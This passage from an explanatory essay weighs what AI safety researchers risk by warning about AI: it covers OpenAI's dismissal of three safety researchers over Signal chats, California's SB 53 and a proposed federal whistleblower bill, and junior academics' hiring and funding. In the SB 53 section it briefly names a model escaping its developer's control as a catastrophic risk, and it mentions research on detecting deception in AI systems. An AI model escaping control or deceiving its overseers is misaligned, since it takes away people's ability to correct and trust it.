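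The three employees' signatures on the July statement are weak evidence that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out. If only a tenth of OpenAI's staff had signed, the chance that three employees picked at random had all signed would be one in a thousand. But safety researchers were presumably much more likely to sign than other staff, and if 70 percent of them did, the chance that three of them all signed is about one in three. OpenAI had also endorsed the statement, and its research leaders say they agree that humans should be able to monitor advanced models. A dispute over how much outsiders should see is a more plausible motive than one over the danger.

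Both sides could be partly right. The three may have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome, much as the academy's members scrutinized Sagan's record but let less famous nominees through. To find out, one would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work. Korbak says that disappearing messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley. In an earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

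Employees deciding whether to speak don't know the company's real reason either. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account were entirely true, because a cautious employee will avoid all such conversations when the company won't say which one it objected to.

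### What the law protects

The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report either a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. One such risk is a model escaping its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

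If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This would matter in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the employer cites a different reason for the dismissal.

But SB 53 covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it protects only their reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. It would not have covered Coxon's posts on X, even if he had stayed at Anthropic. A court might also find that a warning of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is not specific enough to be protected. Balesni's internal proposals would more likely be protected than his conversations with Greenblatt.

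The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further. As introduced, it would protect AI workers across the country who tell regulators, Congress or their own companies about serious dangers, even when no law has been broken, and employers could not make them waive that protection. Wiblin reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft of another federal bill, which would override most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Its final wording would determine whether SB 53's protection for employees survives.

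None of these laws applies to a colleague who stops inviting her to meetings because he thinks she is hysterical. They are also of little use against a rival company that declines to interview her, because companies turn down most applicants and rarely explain why. Only a few companies train the largest models, so even one refusal removes a good part of the jobs open to her.

### Junior academics

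The best-known accounts of what people lose by warning about AI come from company employees, and there is much less evidence about doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in universities. AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers how likely extinction was, but their answers don't show how they would rate a job applicant who had warned of it. Claims about how such warnings affect hiring and reviewing are therefore mostly inference.

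As with other public work, a candidate for a permanent post has more to fear than a tenured professor, because she depends on a few letters and votes. But she can apply to many departments. If she applies to 40 and has a 5 percent chance at each, her chance of at least one offer is 87 percent. If a quarter of the departments reject her outright because she signed a statement on AI extinction risk, that chance falls to 79 percent. This is a much smaller loss than an employee faces when her company turns against her, though it would be larger if the hostile departments were also the ones best suited to her research.

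Universities don't completely shield PhD students from AI companies. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2022, so many students who criticize a company may be criticizing a future employer. Some also depend on companies for internships, computing credits or access to models. In March 2024, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter asking AI companies not to suspend the accounts of people who test their models in good faith. The letter was about testing rather than public warnings, but a student who needs a company's model for her thesis has the same reason to be careful about both.

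Some donors, however, pay for research on these dangers. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, offers doctoral fellowships in "AI existential safety", with a stipend of $40,000 a year at American universities. In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Young astronomers who campaigned against nuclear weapons in Sagan's time had no comparable fund.

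These grants reward research on the dangers, not public warnings. A student who studies how to detect deception in AI systems can win one without signing a public letter, and a student who campaigns but does weak research probably won't. The money may still make it easier to speak, because a student whose stipend comes from a donor worried about extinction has less to fear from a skeptical department. But the funding also gives skeptics a reason to doubt her independence, and when the fellowship ends she will need a job from people who may share those doubts.
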